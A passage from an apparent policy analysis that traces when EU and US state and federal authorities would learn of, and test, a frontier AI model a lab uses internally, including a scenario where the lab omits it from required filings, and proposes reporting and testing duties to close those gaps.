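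The Code of Practice would not fill the gap. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The lab could keep that promise without sending anyone a report on this model.

| First date on which a government | Released in September | Never released |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the model exists | December 28, 2026 (likely) | June 30, 2027 (likely), or December 28, 2026, if the lab sends the EU a notice |
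| Knows what it can do | Shortly after August 29 (goodwill); September 28 (certain) | No date |
| Has tested it | August 29 (goodwill) | No date |

The state summaries matter much more in this version. They are the only documents the lab would certainly have to file while it used the model, and they might not name it. If they did, a California official who saw the same unfamiliar name in June, September and December, with no release, could work out that the lab was keeping the model to itself. The official might have to keep this within the office, but New York's DIGIT may pass its copy to "other governmental entities". The New York State Senate text doesn't define that phrase or limit it to American entities, so DIGIT could arguably alert the AI Office as well as a federal agency.

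The lab could still invite CAISI or AISI to test the model. But without a release date, neither would have an obvious reason to expect an invitation or notice that none had come.

### If the lab's leaders leave it out of their filings

In the last version, the lab releases the model in September as before, but its leaders left it out of the EU notice and the state summaries. Several records would then conflict with those filings.

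| Filing that omits the model | Record that conflicts with it | Who would have to compare them |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice | Training dates and compute in the technical documentation | The AI Office |
| State summaries | The EU model report, which describes how the lab has used the model | A state attorney general and the AI Office together |
| State summaries | The lab's own risk assessments and records of who used the model | A state attorney general with a subpoena, or Illinois's outside auditor from 2028 |
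| State summaries | An employee's report to California's attorney general | The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services |
| Any of them | Complaints through the lab's internal whistleblower channel | The lab's directors, or an investigator with a subpoena |

The AI Office could make the first comparison alone. The second is harder because the AI Office receives the model report, while California and New York receive the summaries. The public transparency report would not help much, since it must give the release date but not when the lab's staff began using the model. Comparing California's summaries with New York's would not reveal the model if both left it out, so even the secure channel between states that Narayan proposes would not be enough.

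Employees have better legal protection than they would if the lab had merely kept a model private, because leaving the model out of a required summary probably breaks SB 53. The law expressly preserves the right of employees outside the safety team to report such violations under California's general whistleblower law. The attorney general may also pass safety employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government.

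The Illinois auditor may have the best view of activity inside the lab. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary to check compliance, including compliance with the duty to send internal-use summaries. The lab pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The first audit may not cover 2027, though.

### What would bring the dates forward

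The most useful addition for learning that the model exists would be a federal duty to report any planned run above 10^26 operations within two weeks of setting aside the chips, whatever the company plans to do with the model. If the model were never released, the date when a government would likely learn of it would move up from June 30 to December 28. In the original case, the EU already gets notice on December 28, but the US government would learn of the model eight months sooner than it might now.

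The paperwork would take little extra effort, because the lab has to make the estimate anyway. The bigger drawback is the risk that competitors would learn from a leak when a lab was about to train. Requiring notice 60 days before training could let officials know even earlier, but this lab would have had to wait until February 12 to start.

New York could require a lab to send DIGIT its test results before staff begin using a new model extensively. That would move the date by which DIGIT is guaranteed to know what the model can do from September 28 to March 29. DIGIT might be able to require this by rule, without a new statute, for models with some connection to New York.

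The lab should already have most of the results, so the main burden would fall on DIGIT. It would have to protect detailed evidence about hacking and biological weapons, and find people who could understand it. *Newsday* reported DIGIT's first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

Congress could require labs to give CAISI access to a new frontier model, with its safeguards off, on the day internal use begins. Testing could then start on March 29 instead of August 29, even if the lab was unwilling or had no plans to release the model. If Congress passed only one of these duties, this one would be best, because testers would know that the model existed and could measure what it can do.

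Computing would be a small part of the cost, judging by AISI's tests. Staff would cost far more. The Institute for Progress's proposed budget for CAISSI would add at least $74 million a year. A three-week test would also delay the lab if it had to wait for the results, because its researchers couldn't use the model until April 19. But if they started at once, they might spend those weeks using a model that the testers were about to find dangerous.
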